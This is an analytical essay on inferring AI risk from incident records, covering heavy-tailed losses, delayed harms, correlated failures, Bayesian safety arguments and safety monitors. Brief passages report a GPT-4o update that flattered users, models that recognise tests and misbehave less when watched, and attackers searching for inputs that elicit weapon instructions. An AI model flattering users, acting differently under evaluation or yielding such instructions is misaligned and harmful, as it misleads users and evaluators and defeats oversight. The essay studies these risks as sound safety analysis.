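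A low ceiling on the harm from a single event solves the problem. A robotaxi crash can kill only the people in or near the vehicles, so a few thousand crashes would give a fair idea of the average harm per crash. If a company stops an AI system from making any payment above $10,000, its record of payment errors becomes much more informative, as long as the system can't make many bad payments at once.

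### Data breaches and cyber losses

Losses from computer crime are a closer comparison to AI than wars are. *Data breaches in the catastrophe framework & beyond* (Wheatley, Hofmann and Sornette, 2019) studied 1,713 US breaches between 2005 and 2017 that each exposed more than 10,000 personal records. One in ten exposed more than a million, which implies a tail index of about 0.5. The largest breach exposed 3 billion records, about a fifth of all the records exposed in the 1,713 breaches.

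They also forecast how many records hackers would expose in the United States in the second half of 2018. Their median prediction was 0.5 billion, with a 5% chance of more than 7 billion, which would have roughly doubled the historical total. The outcome was close to the median, but a forecast with the same median and no allowance for 7 billion would have looked just as accurate.

The tail index depends on how an analyst measures harm. The cost of a breach rises more slowly than the number of records. Wheatley and colleagues cite one estimate that cost grows as the 0.76 power of size, and another, which includes larger breaches, that puts the power at 0.3. Dividing the tail index for records by this power gives the index for dollars. An index of 0.5 for records therefore becomes 0.66 with the first power, which implies an infinite mean, or 1.7 with the second, which implies a finite one.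 Studies that measured cyber losses in money found indices of 0.6 to 0.7, which favours the first figure.

In *Simplifying Cyber Cat(astrophe)s with Cyber Kittens*, Henderson, Solomko and colleagues (2026) used small cyber events to estimate how often very large ones occur. They took insurance claims from 2020 to 2024 for events that cost less than $1 billion, used the number of victims as a stand-in for loss, and compared the results with 24 cyber catastrophes from the past 30 years. Events were five to seven times rarer with each tenfold increase in size. By extrapolation, they expect an event costing $100 billion to $250 billion about once every 206 years.

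The uncertainty grows as we extrapolate further beyond the data. An event 100 times larger is 25 times rarer if each tenfold increase in size divides the probability by five, and 49 times rarer if it divides the probability by seven. For an event 10,000 times larger, the figures are 625 and about 2,400.

| Harm | Tail index | How much rarer an event ten times larger is | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
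| Battle deaths in interstate wars | 0.53 | 3 times | Clauset |
| Deaths in all large conflicts | 0.67 | 5 times | Cirillo and Taleb |
| Cyber losses | 0.6–0.7 | 4 to 5 times | Chen and Wang |
| Cyber events, by number of victims | 0.70–0.85 | 5 to 7 times | Henderson and colleagues |
| Losses from nuclear power accidents | 0.6–0.7 | 4 to 5 times | Chen and Wang |
| Banks' operational losses | 0.7–1.2 | 5 to 16 times | Chen and Wang |
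| Earthquake losses | 0.6–1.5 | 4 to 32 times | Chen and Wang |

Chen and Wang chose their examples to show that infinite-mean models are useful, so the table is not a fair sample of all risks. They note that returns on financial assets typically have a finite mean. The table makes a heavy tail plausible for AI harm but gives no value for the index.

### When the worst events have a different cause

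Extrapolating from small events to large ones assumes that both come from the same process. Henderson and colleagues make this assumption explicit, treating events below $1 billion as different from catastrophes only in magnitude. That may be reasonable for cyberattacks, since the same malicious program can hit ten companies or ten thousand. It is harder to believe for AI, because a mistaken refund and a pandemic are unlikely to come from the same process.

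Suppose that ordinary AI incidents cause one death per hundred incidents, and that one incident in 100,000 is an attack in which an AI system helps someone make a pathogen that kills a million people. These attacks add an average of ten deaths per incident, a thousand times as many as all the other incidents combined. A record of 10,000 incidents has a 90% chance of containing no such attack. A curve fitted to a record without one could describe the ordinary incidents perfectly and still understate expected deaths by a factor of a thousand.

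The same assumption can make a risk look too high. A Pareto curve fitted to robotaxi collisions would give some probability to a single collision that killed 10,000 people, which is physically impossible.

Estimates of how often the deadliest catastrophes occur depend on the range of event sizes used to fit the curve. *Analyzing the Historical Rate of Catastrophes* counts 11 events since 1500 that killed at least 1% of the world's population within a decade, a rate of about 2% a year. Above that size, the fitted tail index is about 1, which implies a rate of about 0.2% a year for events that kill at least 10%. The same curve would predict a rate of 20% a year for events that kill at least 0.1%, but the observed rate was about 8%. Missing records of smaller disasters may explain part of that difference. An analyst who fitted a line between the observed rates for the 0.1% and 1% events would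 get a tail index of 0.6 and predict the 10% events two and a half times as often.

The 11 events were all wars, famines or epidemics. Their frequency is useful evidence about future events of these kinds, including any that AI helps to cause, but the record has no examples of a catastrophe that AI causes in some new way. Even war may have changed. Cirillo and Taleb point out that a Roman war could not have spread to Australia, while a modern one could reach everyone.

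### How severe AI incidents have been

The 1,498 incidents in the MIT tracker are among the best public data on the severity of AI harm, but they can't provide a tail index. The tracker rates severity from 0 to 5, which ranks incidents but doesn't measure how much worse one is than another. For direct financial harm, Giudici and colleagues report 1,166 incidents rated 1 and only 10 rated 5. If a 5 meant any loss above $100 million, the ratings would be the same whether those ten incidents cost a little over $1 billion in total or more than $1 trillion.

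Giudici and colleagues calculate how concentrated the ratings are, but this does not measure how heavy the tail is, and they warn that a high value does not indicate greater severity. Environmental harm has the highest concentration of the ten kinds of harm because nearly all incidents have the same low rating for it.

Nobody appears to have published a tail index for AI incidents in general. An estimate would be imprecise even if the tracker had an exact dollar loss for every incident instead of a rating. If the largest 5% of its 1,498 incidents (75 incidents) gave an estimated index of 1.1, the 95% interval would run from about 0.85 to 1.35. The average loss above the threshold could then be anywhere from about four times the threshold to infinite. If the true index were 1.1, an analyst would need roughly 300 incidents above the threshold for an even chance of ruling out an infinite mean.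 If those were again the largest 5%, the full dataset would need about 6,000 incidents with measured losses, four times as many as the tracker contains.

In *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, Trout, Koyejo and colleagues (2026), who include staff from insurance companies and AI developers, describe "signs of thickening tails". They argue that the worst incidents have become more severe, from chatbots that invented refund policies in 2022 to lawsuits over deaths in 2025.

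A new worst incident is weak evidence of a heavier tail, because the largest event in a record tends to grow with the number of events. For a Pareto distribution with tail index α, the largest of n events grows in proportion to n^(1/α). Trout and colleagues report that business spending on the most advanced AI more than quadrupled in 2025. If the number of incidents also quadrupled and the tail index stayed at 1.1, the largest incident would typically be about 3.5 times as large (4^(1/1.1) ≈ 3.5).

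Their better argument is that AI agents, which carry out tasks with little supervision, are gaining capabilities faster than they are becoming reliable. They report that the length of task these agents can complete doubles about every four months. A system that can do more without a human check can also do more damage before anyone stops it. That is a good reason to expect larger losses, but the size of the increase is unknown. Trout and colleagues expect loss data to lag behind the technology. If they are right, a tail index estimated from old incidents would describe systems that companies had already replaced.

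## Delayed harm, changing systems and shared failures

Past data can be a poor guide to future risk, as when a tail index describes systems that companies have already replaced. The rule of three assumes that every past use is an equal, independent test of the next one. That assumption fails when harm takes years to appear, when the system has changed since the earlier uses, or when several uses share a flaw.

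### Waiting for harm to appear

The latency of a harm is the time between the use of a system and the appearance of the harm it caused. Suppose that the use of a chatbot doubles every six months and that a certain harm takes two years to appear. Total use has doubled four times in those two years, so only 1/2⁴, or one sixteenth, of all use so far is old enough to have shown the harm. For a latency L and a doubling time d, the informative share is

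2^(−L/d).

Suppose a harm takes two years to appear after a conversation with a chatbot, and nobody has seen it in 16 billion conversations. If only 1 billion of those conversations are more than two years old, the rule of three puts the harm's rate below 3 in 1 billion. Counting all 16 billion would wrongly lower that bound to 3 in 16 billion. At a rate of 3 in 1 billion, the 15 billion newer conversations would already have caused about 45 cases that have yet to appear.

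The formula multiplies the informative share by the reporting probability r. If people also report only a fifth of the cases that do appear, the bound is 80 times weaker than one based on the simple count.

Slower growth in use makes the record more informative about delayed harm. *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety from past safe operation* (Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini, 2022) proposes rolling out a new type of system in stages and using its safe operation so far to justify each expansion. For delayed harm, this works only if the stages are long compared with the latency. If use doubled every two years instead of every six months, half of it would be old enough for such harm to have appeared.

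Latency usually varies from case to case, so each past use counts in proportion to the share of its eventual harm that has had time to appear. If half the harm appeared after one year and half after three, the informative share would be the average of 1/4 and 1/64, or about 13%, compared with 6% for a fixed latency of two years. Latencies can differ by decades. *Prognosis and prognostic factors of patients with mesothelioma*, a study of 1,353 patients with a cancer caused by asbestos, reports latencies from 19 to 78 years, with a median of 49.

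### The daughters of women who took DES

Diethylstilbestrol (DES) is a synthetic oestrogen that doctors prescribed from 1938 to 1971 to prevent miscarriage. *Risk of clear-cell adenocarcinoma of the vagina and cervix among US women* (White, Weir and colleagues, 2022) cites an estimate that 2 to 4 million women took it during pregnancy. Some of their daughters developed a rare cancer of the vagina or cervix, mostly between the ages of 14 and 22, according to *Cancer of the vagina* (2021). Researchers described the link in 1971, more than 30 years after the first prescriptions.

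If doctors had followed 100,000 of these daughters to age ten and found no cases, the rule of three would have put the risk below 3 in 100,000. *A complete durable response of vaginal clear cell carcinoma with pembrolizumab*, a report on a single patient, gives the risk as about 1 in 750, which is 44 times that limit. A study that followed 4,822 exposed women found four cases, or about 1 in 1,200, which is 28 times the limit.

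Vaginal cancer is rare and usually affects women over 50, so doctors noticed this harm when a cluster of teenagers developed it. The extra heart disease from Vioxx did not stand out in the same way.

Researchers still don't know at what age the extra risk from DES ends, if it does. White and colleagues compared women born between 1947 and 1971, when doctors prescribed DES most often, with women born earlier. At ages 45 to 49, the later group had 186 cases against about 58 expected, but the 95% interval for the ratio ran from 1.1 to 15.8. Cancer registries do not record whose mother took DES, so the comparison had to include millions of women who were never exposed.

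### Harms from AI that could be slow

The evidence for slow harm from AI mostly concerns early signs. One suspected harm is the loss of skill among professionals who rely on AI. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń et al., 2025) studied four Polish clinics that had introduced an AI system to help doctors spot precancerous growths. When doctors worked without the system, they found such growths in 28.4% of patients before its introduction and in 22.4% afterwards. The patients or the workload may also have changed, so the drop does not prove that doctors lost skill. If doctors are missing more growths, the resulting cancers could take a decade to appear.

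Another possible delayed harm is emotional dependence on chatbots. In a four-week trial with 981 people, Fang and colleagues (2025) found that those who used a chatbot more each day were lonelier and more dependent on it by the end. The participants chose how much to use it, so loneliness may have caused the heavy use. The trial was also too short to show the effects of years of heavy use.

Faulty software is the most likely of these to lead to a sudden catastrophe. In 2021, Pearce and colleagues had the coding assistant GitHub Copilot write 1,689 programs for tasks where security mistakes are common, and about 40% were vulnerable to attack. Current systems may do better, but a flaw can sit in widely used software for years before anyone exploits it. Heartbleed, a mistake by a human programmer that exposed passwords and encryption keys on a large share of the world's web servers, went unnoticed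 for two years.

### When the system keeps changing

Predicting from past incidents also assumes stationarity, meaning a stable underlying rate. Lorenzo Strigini, who studies software reliability at City St George's, University of London, agrees with critics that such assumptions are normally wrong. But Strigini (2025) argues in the mailing-list discussion *Autonomous Vehicle Safety* that they are still useful because they give the best case. If a record is too short to support a safety claim even when nothing changes, the claim is certainly too optimistic.

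He compares the problem to certifying airliners. Most large airliners have had low accident rates, but the FAA has to judge whether a new type will be one of the few that kill many passengers before engineers correct a design defect.

New AI models come out far more often than new airliners. In 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May, Opus 4.1 in August and Opus 4.5 in November, about one version every three months. At that pace, a harm with a latency of two years would appear about eight versions after the one that caused it. While a version was still the latest, its developer would have no evidence of such harm from that version's use.

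AI systems' abilities, permissions and users change too. AI agents are completing ever longer tasks. When OpenAI released ChatGPT in 2022, it could only reply with text. By the end of 2025, it could also run code, operate a web browser and place orders with online shops. OpenAI reported 100 million weekly users in November 2023 and 800 million in October 2025, doubling about every eight months. A clean record from 2023 mostly covers a weaker system with fewer permissions and far fewer users.

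### Carrying evidence to a new version

Restarting the count after every update would waste evidence, since most updates leave much of a system's behaviour the same. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) shows how much of the old record an analyst can keep. It uses conservative Bayesian inference, which combines a test record with limited prior beliefs by assuming the least favourable prior consistent with those beliefs.

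In its main example, a company is 90% sure before road testing that version A of its car is at least 100 times less likely than a human driver to cause a death per mile. With that much prior confidence, 69 million miles without a death are enough for 95% confidence that A is at least as safe as human drivers. The company then replaces A with version B, which it believes is no worse. How many more miles B must drive without a death depends on how sure the company is of that belief.

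| Confidence that B is no worse than A | Miles without a death that B still needs |
|---|---|
| 100% | 0 |
| 99% | About 19 million |
| 80% | About 170 million |

If the company is 80% confident that B is no worse than A, B needs more miles than A did, because the company had a stronger reason to trust A's design. The least favourable prior assigns the remaining 20% to the possibility that A is almost perfect and B is as deadly as a human driver. A's clean record doesn't make this possibility less likely, because an almost perfect A would also have had a clean record.

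A longer clean record for A can even reduce confidence in B. By the same formula, if the company is 99% sure that B is no worse than A, 500 million clean miles in A give 99% confidence that B is at least as safe as human drivers, before B has driven at all. After 20 billion clean miles in A, that confidence falls to 91%. A car that only just met the company's goal would be expected to cause about two deaths in 20 billion miles, so having none suggests that A is better than the goal. Under the least favourable prior, B is dangerous only if A is better than the goal, so the same evidence makes it more likely that B is dangerous.

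This odd result disappears under a stronger assumption, which *Arguing safety of an improved autonomous vehicle from safe operation* (Aghazadeh Chakherlou, Salako and Strigini, 2022) calls "unconditional improvement". The assumption is that B is no worse than A with the same high probability, however safe A turns out to be. Confidence in B then rises as A's clean record grows, but only up to that probability. If engineers are 99% sure of the improvement, confidence in B above 99% requires miles driven by B itself, however many A has driven.

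The assumption is reasonable if B is an unchanged A with an added independent monitor that can stop the car. B then fails only when A would have failed and the monitor does not prevent the failure. The assumption is not justified if engineers know only that systems built with B's methods are usually safer than those built with A's.

By this standard, an AI developer can keep using most of its earlier evidence after adding a filter that blocks dangerous answers from an unchanged model, unless the filter creates a new way to cause harm, such as by blocking urgent medical advice. If the developer retrains the model or gives it access to a bank account, the earlier evidence may no longer apply. Aghazadeh Chakherlou and colleagues note that changing a vehicle to improve its performance does not necessarily make it safer.

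Evidence also loses value when the system stays the same but its surroundings change. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao, 2026) considers a self-driving car that has operated safely in autumn and winter and must now show that it is safe in spring and summer. Difficult conditions make up 14% of the winter driving and 9% of the summer driving, which is the reason for being 90% confident that summer is no more dangerous. Even so, 1,000 winter scenarios without a failure replace only about 120 summer ones. This reason for reusing the record would not apply if the car moved to harsher conditions.

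### A better driver in a less safe car

In *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing*, Zhao, Robu and colleagues (2019) accept only as a first approximation that a fixed safety system keeps the overall risk steady while the model behind it changes. The assumption is approximate because a changed model produces different failures for the safety system to catch.

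Terrosi, Strigini and Bondavalli (2022), in *Impact of Machine Learning on Safety Monitors*, tested the idea in simulation. They trained a neural network to drive a car and saved five versions of it during training. A separate monitor detected obstacles with laser sensors and could brake the car. They ran each version through 2,400 scenarios without the monitor, then replayed the trips and let the monitor brake in the last two seconds before a crash.

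In trips with twice the usual number of other vehicles, the fifth version crashed 26% less often than the second when both drove without the monitor, but 18% more often when both had it. The fifth version had learned to avoid many of the crashes that the monitor could prevent, so a larger share of its remaining crashes were ones the monitor could not prevent.

Averaged over all levels of difficulty, the monitored car had 0.154 crashes per kilometre with the second version and 0.174 with the fifth. An analyst who assumed that the monitor would stop the same share of crashes as before would have predicted 0.107 for the fifth. The cars crashed every few kilometres even with the monitor, and Terrosi and colleagues do not claim that their numbers apply to real cars. Their experiment shows only that a safety argument can't assume that such reversals won't happen. The same could happen with a chatbot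 if a new model made fewer dangerous mistakes but the remaining ones were subtle enough to pass the old filter.

### When copies fail together

In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, that made it flatter users and endorse their bad ideas. The fault affected users worldwide at once, and OpenAI withdrew the update within days. Ordinary software can fail the same way. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers in a single day. Those computers' earlier trouble-free days were not millions of separate tests of whether such an update could happen.

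Statisticians describe this loss of information with an effective sample size, the number of independent trials that would carry as much information as a larger number of correlated ones. Suppose that every pair of uses has the same correlation c. The variance of the average outcome over n uses is then 1 + (n − 1)c times what it would be if the uses were independent, so the effective sample size is

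n / (1 + (n − 1)c).

For rare failures, c is roughly the chance that one use fails given that another has failed. If c is 0.01, each failure among a million uses comes with about 10,000 others. If failures arrive in bursts of that size, there are only about 100 chances to see a burst in a million uses.

| Correlation between uses | Independent uses that a million are worth | Upper bound after a clean record |
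|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000,000 | 3 in a million |
| 0.0001 | 9,900 | 3 in 10,000 |
| 0.01 | 100 | 3% |
| 0.1 | 10 | 26% |
| 1 | 1 | 95% |

The effective sample size never exceeds 1/c, however large n becomes. When c is 0.01, the limit is 100 independent uses, so a billion uses provide almost no more evidence than a million.

This model is simple. In practice, the correlation c varies between uses and with the kind of failure, so no single value suits all AI incidents. A chatbot's arithmetic mistakes may depend almost entirely on the question, which makes c close to 0. If a stolen password let an attacker control every copy, c would be close to 1.

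Engineers who test software have mostly studied failures that cluster in time. Salako and Zhao (2022) review several causes in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*. A first failure may corrupt a program's memory and make the next failure more likely, or a program may receive a series of similar inputs that all trigger the same fault. In *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, Salako and Muhammad (2026) call independence "only approximate, at best" even for repeated decisions by one version of a car's safety monitor in one type of traffic.

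Salako and Zhao use a model with two unknowns, the overall probability of failure p and the probability λ that a failure follows immediately after another. For small p, the chance of n uses in a row without a failure is about e^(−np(1 − λ)), which gives an upper bound of

p ≈ 3 / (n(1 − λ)).

If λ is 0.9, failures come in runs of ten on average, and the bound is ten times weaker than the rule of three. Unlike in the model with a fixed correlation between all pairs, more use always tightens the bound here, because the correlation between two uses fades as they get further apart.

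A clean record can't reveal λ, since it contains no failures to show whether they cluster. This helps explain the paper's finding that a system with no failures in testing sometimes deserves less confidence than one with a few. Scattered failures would be evidence against clustering. Salako and Zhao also find that if an assessor has too little confidence in a system beforehand, a long enough clean record will reduce that confidence further.

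A calculation that assumes independence can still give a cautious answer in some cases. *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (2022) derives bounds for records with no failures, and includes the assessor's doubts about independence in those bounds from the start.

### Attackers and recognisable tests

Attackers choose their inputs deliberately. Suppose one message in a trillion would make a chatbot give complete instructions for a biological weapon. A billion ordinary messages would have a 99.9% chance of not including that message. An attacker who found it with an automated search could use it every time, so the probability of failure would rise from one in a trillion to nearly 1 without any change in the chatbot.

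An attacker can also choose when to strike. A hostile government that found a flaw in a widely used model might keep it secret until the model was running power stations. Until then, the incident record would be clean whether or not the flaw existed, so it would not be evidence either way. Records are more informative about less patient attackers. Criminals try to make money from AI systems every day, and their failures are evidence that a system can resist attack, at least by people with similar skills and tools.

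Tests before release have a related weakness if a model behaves differently when it detects one. Researchers and developers have reported that leading models can often tell a test from real use, and that some misbehave less when they do. Suppose that a model recognises a share d of the tests and never causes harm in those. After n tests without harm, the upper bound on its rate of harm in real use is

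3 / ((1 − d)n).

If the model recognises 90% of the tests, the bound is ten times weaker. If it could be recognising nearly all of them, the tests give no useful bound, and running more of the same tests doesn't help. A model may recognise tests and still behave equally well in real use, so recognition alone is not a sign of danger. Records of real use avoid the problem, unless the model behaves well only while it has few permissions.

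### Fixes and reliability growth

Change can also make old data too pessimistic, because developers correct the causes of incidents. Software engineers estimate such improvement with reliability growth models. A simple one, the Goel–Okumoto model, assumes that a program starts with a fixed number of faults, that each is equally likely to cause a failure, and that programmers remove a fault completely the first time it does so, without adding new ones. If there are a faults and each causes failures at rate b, the expected failure rate after an amount of use t is

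a × b × e^(−bt).

Suppose that a chatbot starts with 100 faults and each causes an average of one incident per million conversations, for an initial rate of 100 incidents per million. After 3 million conversations, about 95 faults have each caused an incident and been repaired, and the remaining five cause 5 incidents per million. The average over the whole record is about 32 per million, so an analyst who ignored the repairs would overstate the current risk of ordinary incidents more than sixfold.

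But this process finds common faults first. If the chatbot also had a fault that caused a catastrophe once in a billion conversations, that fault would have a 99.7% chance of remaining after the 3 million. Repairs after smaller incidents would reduce the risk of that catastrophe only if they happened to remove its cause.

Other growth models allow faults to differ in frequency or repairs to make things worse. Zhao and colleagues applied eight of them to 51 months of Waymo's test driving, during which human drivers had to take over 528 times. Most of the models proved too optimistic or too pessimistic, with Goel–Okumoto on the optimistic side. After the researchers corrected each model for its past errors, the better ones predicted a median distance of 7,000 to 8,000 miles to the next takeover. These models can give useful forecasts for events this common, although takeovers are a poor measure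 of safety.

Even an accurate growth model can't establish how reliable a system is after its latest change. An update might raise the failure rate sharply, and the model's forecast would not reflect that until the next failure. Zhao and colleagues therefore recommend growth models for planning tests but not for deciding whether a system meets a very low limit on serious failures. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) similarly concludes that every new version of a self-driving car's software needs some road testing of its own.

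## Combining a clean record with evidence from design and testing

Two papers from 1993 described how little a clean record shows about the software in aircraft and nuclear reactors. Much of the later work on combining test records with other evidence is a response to them.

### Why testing takes too long

In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, NASA engineers Butler and Finelli calculated how long a tester would have to wait to see a flight-control computer fail once. The computer's target failure probability was one in a billion for a ten-hour flight, which means one failure every 10 billion hours on average.

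| Copies on test | Expected wait for one failure |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1.14 million years |
| 10 | 114,000 years |
| 100 | 11,400 years |
| 10,000 | 114 years |

They expected that cost would rarely allow more than ten copies. AI models don't have this limit, because millions of people can use one at the same time. A million copies running day and night would complete 10 billion hours in about 14 months. But those hours would be much weaker evidence than they seem if the copies shared a flaw, and somebody would still have to check which answers were wrong.

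Fixing faults as they appear doesn't shorten the wait enough. One program in Butler and Finelli's data failed on 98% of inputs after its first repair and on fewer than 0.1% after its sixth. If that trend continued, programmers would have to remove 23 faults to reach the target, and the 23rd alone would take about 340,000 years to appear.

*Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) reports the same pattern in tests of a military-style command and control system. Between the 40th and the 130th failure, total testing time grew almost twelvefold, while the expected time to the next failure grew less than fourfold. The paper also cites data on some large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in 5,000 years of running.

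They also considered a test with no failures. An assessor with no other knowledge of the system would need to see a billion hours without failure before giving even odds that the next billion would also be free of failures, as under Laplace's rule.

The software may still be reliable. Littlewood and Strigini mention American telephone exchanges that ran complex software and reportedly met a limit of three minutes' downtime a year, at least until a large outage in January 1990. They argue that nobody could have known this before the exchanges had been in use for a long time.

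### Why redundant versions fail together

Aircraft engineers get very low failure rates from ordinary hardware by installing several copies of a part. The equivalent for software is to have separate teams write three versions of a program and let the majority decide. Suppose that each version gives a wrong answer once in a million runs, and that the program runs once a second. If the versions fail independently, the chance that at least two of them fail on the same run is about

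3 × (10⁻⁶)² = 3 × 10⁻¹²,

or roughly 1 in 100 million per hour. Without independence, Butler and Finelli calculate, the hourly figure could be anything from zero to about 1%.

Testing can't settle whether the versions fail independently. In one example, each version fails once in 100,000 hours and two versions fail together once in 10 million hours, a thousand times as often as independence would predict. A 100-year test would still have about a 92% chance of showing no joint failure, and an analyst might mistake that for proof of independence.

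When versions of a program fail often enough to study, their failures are not independent. John Knight and Nancy Leveson ran 27 versions of one program on a million inputs each. The versions failed on an average of 7 inputs in 10,000, and they failed on the same inputs so often that the researchers could reject independence at 99% confidence.

Littlewood and Strigini explain why this can happen even if the teams never communicate. Some inputs are harder than others, so a failure by one version suggests a hard input, on which another version is also more likely to fail. Suppose that 1% of inputs are hard, and that each version fails on a random tenth of those and on nothing else. Each version then fails on 1 input in 1,000. If failures were independent across all inputs, two versions would fail together on 1 input in a million, but they actually do so on 1 in 10,000.

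AI developers face the same problem when they use one model to check another. Two models trained on much of the same text may well fail on the same requests. The checker can still catch many errors, as extra software versions do, but developers can't calculate the combined failure rate by multiplying the separate ones.

### What else an assessor can use

Assessors judge an aircraft by its flying hours and also by who designed it, which methods the designers used, what the design reviews found and how similar aircraft have performed. A Bayesian assessor can express this additional evidence as a prior.

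A short record barely changes a prior, so an assessor can reach a strong conclusion only by starting with a strong prior. In an example from Littlewood and Strigini, an assessor wants to show that a system has an even chance of running for a million hours without a failure, but can test it for only a thousand hours. To reach that conclusion, the assessor must more or less believe it before testing starts.

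Littlewood and Strigini doubted that the usual evidence could justify such a belief. By Laplace's rule, a development method that has succeeded ten times out of ten has only about a 92% chance of succeeding again. Even that estimate holds only if the new product is similar to the old ones, and they knew of no convincing way to measure similarity between programs.

A mathematical proof that a program meets its specification is stronger evidence, but the proof may contain a mistake, and the formal description of the program and its surroundings that it relies on may be wrong. Combining a good development method, a proof and a long clean test justifies more confidence than any of them alone. Littlewood and Strigini concluded that this added confidence would still fall far short of what the most demanding targets require.

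They suggested setting lower reliability requirements for the software. Under British nuclear guidance at the time, no one could assume that safety-critical software would fail less often than once in 10,000 demands, so plants also needed separate safety mechanisms.

In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) thought their earlier message still held. Faster computers had made very long simulated tests possible, so the doubts were now about whether the test equipment was trustworthy and could tell right answers from wrong ones. They were disappointed that engineers still did not collect evidence on how often "proved" properties turned out to be false. Users of IEC 61508 had not agreed on what following its recommended practices showed about a system's reliability.

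They also said that their earlier paper is often misread as setting a fixed numerical limit on what anyone could show. The limit depends on the system and the evidence. In *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, Ashmore (2014) similarly argued that engineers can put a number on software reliability in at least one meaningful case, but probably not in every case.

### Conservative Bayesian inference step by step

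Assessors rarely have an opinion about every possible failure rate, so they usually choose a prior with a convenient shape, and that shape affects the answer. Conservative Bayesian inference instead assumes the least favourable prior that fits the few beliefs the assessor can support.

The self-driving car in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, which needed 69 million miles without a death for 95% confidence that it was at least as safe as human drivers, shows how the calculation works. The limit p is the human rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. The assessor has to state three things:

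- **The engineering goal, ε.** The company designed the car to be 100 times safer than human drivers, so ε = p/100.
- **The prior confidence, θ.** Before any road testing, the assessor is 90% sure that the car meets this goal.
- **The lowest possible rate.** No car can do better than one death in 10¹⁵ miles, because a tyre or an engine can fail even if the software is perfect.

Infinitely many priors fit these statements. For a record with no deaths, the least favourable one puts 90% of the probability exactly at the goal, the highest rate that the assessor's belief allows, and the other 10% just above the human rate. Moving that 10% to a much higher rate would be less cautious, because a very dangerous car would probably have killed someone during the test, so a clean record would remove most of the doubt.

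After n miles without a death, the assessor's confidence that the car is within the limit is at least

θ(1 − ε)ⁿ ÷ [θ(1 − ε)ⁿ + (1 − θ)(1 − p)ⁿ].

Confidence of 95% means odds of 19 to 1. Setting the formula to 95% and solving for n gives

n ≈ ln[19(1 − θ)/θ] ÷ (p − ε).

With θ = 0.9, this is 0.747 ÷ (1.08 × 10⁻⁸), or about 69 million miles, though the answer changes greatly with θ. Kalra and Paddock's calculation, which uses no prior, gives 275 million miles.

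| Prior confidence that the car meets its goal | Miles without a death needed for 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 1% | 699 million |
| 10% | 476 million |
| 50% | 273 million |
| 80% | 144 million |
| 90% | 69 million |
| 95% | 0 |

With this method, the record can't support a limit stricter than the engineering goal, however far the car drives without a death, because the assessor has given no reason to believe the car is safer than that. If the limit is less than about a third above the goal, an assessor with 90% prior confidence also needs more miles than the rule of three requires.

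After a single death, the same method would require about 1.6 billion miles in total, more than 20 times as many as before. The least favourable prior now puts the 90% on an almost perfect car, with one death in 10¹⁵ miles. Such a car would hardly ever have killed anyone in the test, so the death is strong evidence that the car being tested is not that safe. The requirement would fall to about 920 million miles if the assessor could show that no car does better than one death in 10¹² miles, a limit that made no difference when the record was clean.

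The least favourable prior also depends on the question. The prior that gives the lowest confidence in a limit is different from the one that gives the highest expected death rate. An analyst who uses one in place of the other will get a result that looks cautious but is too optimistic.

The method needs little testing when the target is less demanding. Zhao and colleagues give the example of vehicles that inspect offshore rigs, which have a goal of one failure in 10,000 and a limit of one in 1,000. With 90% prior confidence, the formula requires about 830 trials without a failure, while the rule of three requires almost 3,000. A hospital could use the same figures for an AI system that drafts prescriptions, and check whether 90% was reasonable by looking at the error rates of similar systems in other hospitals.

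### When the record omits the type of failure

In their August 2026 paper, Salako and Muhammad asked what happens to such conclusions when the record shows that a system failed but not how. They considered a monitor that checks an automated car's plans and either allows them or intervenes. The monitor can fail by intervening when there is no danger or by allowing a dangerous plan. The paper proves four mathematical results and applies them to invented scenarios, with no data from real cars.

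In the main scenario, the assessor is 90% sure that the monitor fails in at most about one in 9 billion decisions, and wants 95% confidence in some weaker limit. If the record contains no failures, the missing detail makes no difference, because there is nothing to classify.

After one failure, the assessor's confidence can depend heavily on whether the record gives the type of failure. Suppose the assessor has set a lower bound on the monitor's total failure rate but not on the rate for each type. The least favourable prior can then put the 90% on a monitor that sometimes intervenes needlessly but never misses a danger. If the record doesn't give the type, such a monitor could have produced the failure, and further clean operation can restore the lost confidence. But if the record shows a missed danger, that monitor is ruled out. All the probability then moves to an unreliable monitor, and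 no amount of clean operation will restore the assessor's confidence.

The result is less extreme if the assessor has evidence that every real monitor sometimes makes both kinds of mistake. Even then, if the failure comes after about 900 billion correct decisions, the assessor needs about 10 trillion more to recover, roughly a thousand times as many as with the vaguer record.

So an assessor can become more confident just because the record leaves something out, even with a method designed to be cautious. To avoid this, Salako and Muhammad propose repeating the calculation for every combination of failure types that the record allows and using the lowest resulting confidence.

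The same problem could affect records of AI incidents. A log might label both a refusal to give urgent medical advice and instructions for a weapon as an "unsafe response". If a developer is confident because it believes its model almost never gives weapons instructions, it needs a log that separates the two to test that belief. Salako and Muhammad do not model failures that the log misses or labels wrongly, so real records could be weaker evidence than their results suggest.

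### Finding a prior for a general-purpose model

Before using this method on a general-purpose AI model, an assessor needs to justify the prior. For conventional safety software, much of the justification comes from checking the program against a specification of what it must do in each situation. Nobody has a complete specification for a model that must respond safely to any request. Engineers also can't work out how a trained network will behave by inspecting its billions of internal numbers, as they can with ordinary code.

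The car example avoids this problem because *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* bases its 90% on safety subsystems that are separate from the network. These subsystems do simple things, such as bringing the car to a stop, and engineers can verify them by conventional methods.

Some uses of AI allow safeguards that work independently of the model. If a model controls a chemical plant, a mechanical valve that opens at a fixed pressure works the same way whatever the model does. The valve's test history could justify a strong prior against explosions from excess pressure, though not against other accidents. Chatbots have no comparable safeguard against dangerous advice, because whether a paragraph would help someone make a pathogen depends on its meaning, and the filters that judge meaning are usually trained networks themselves.

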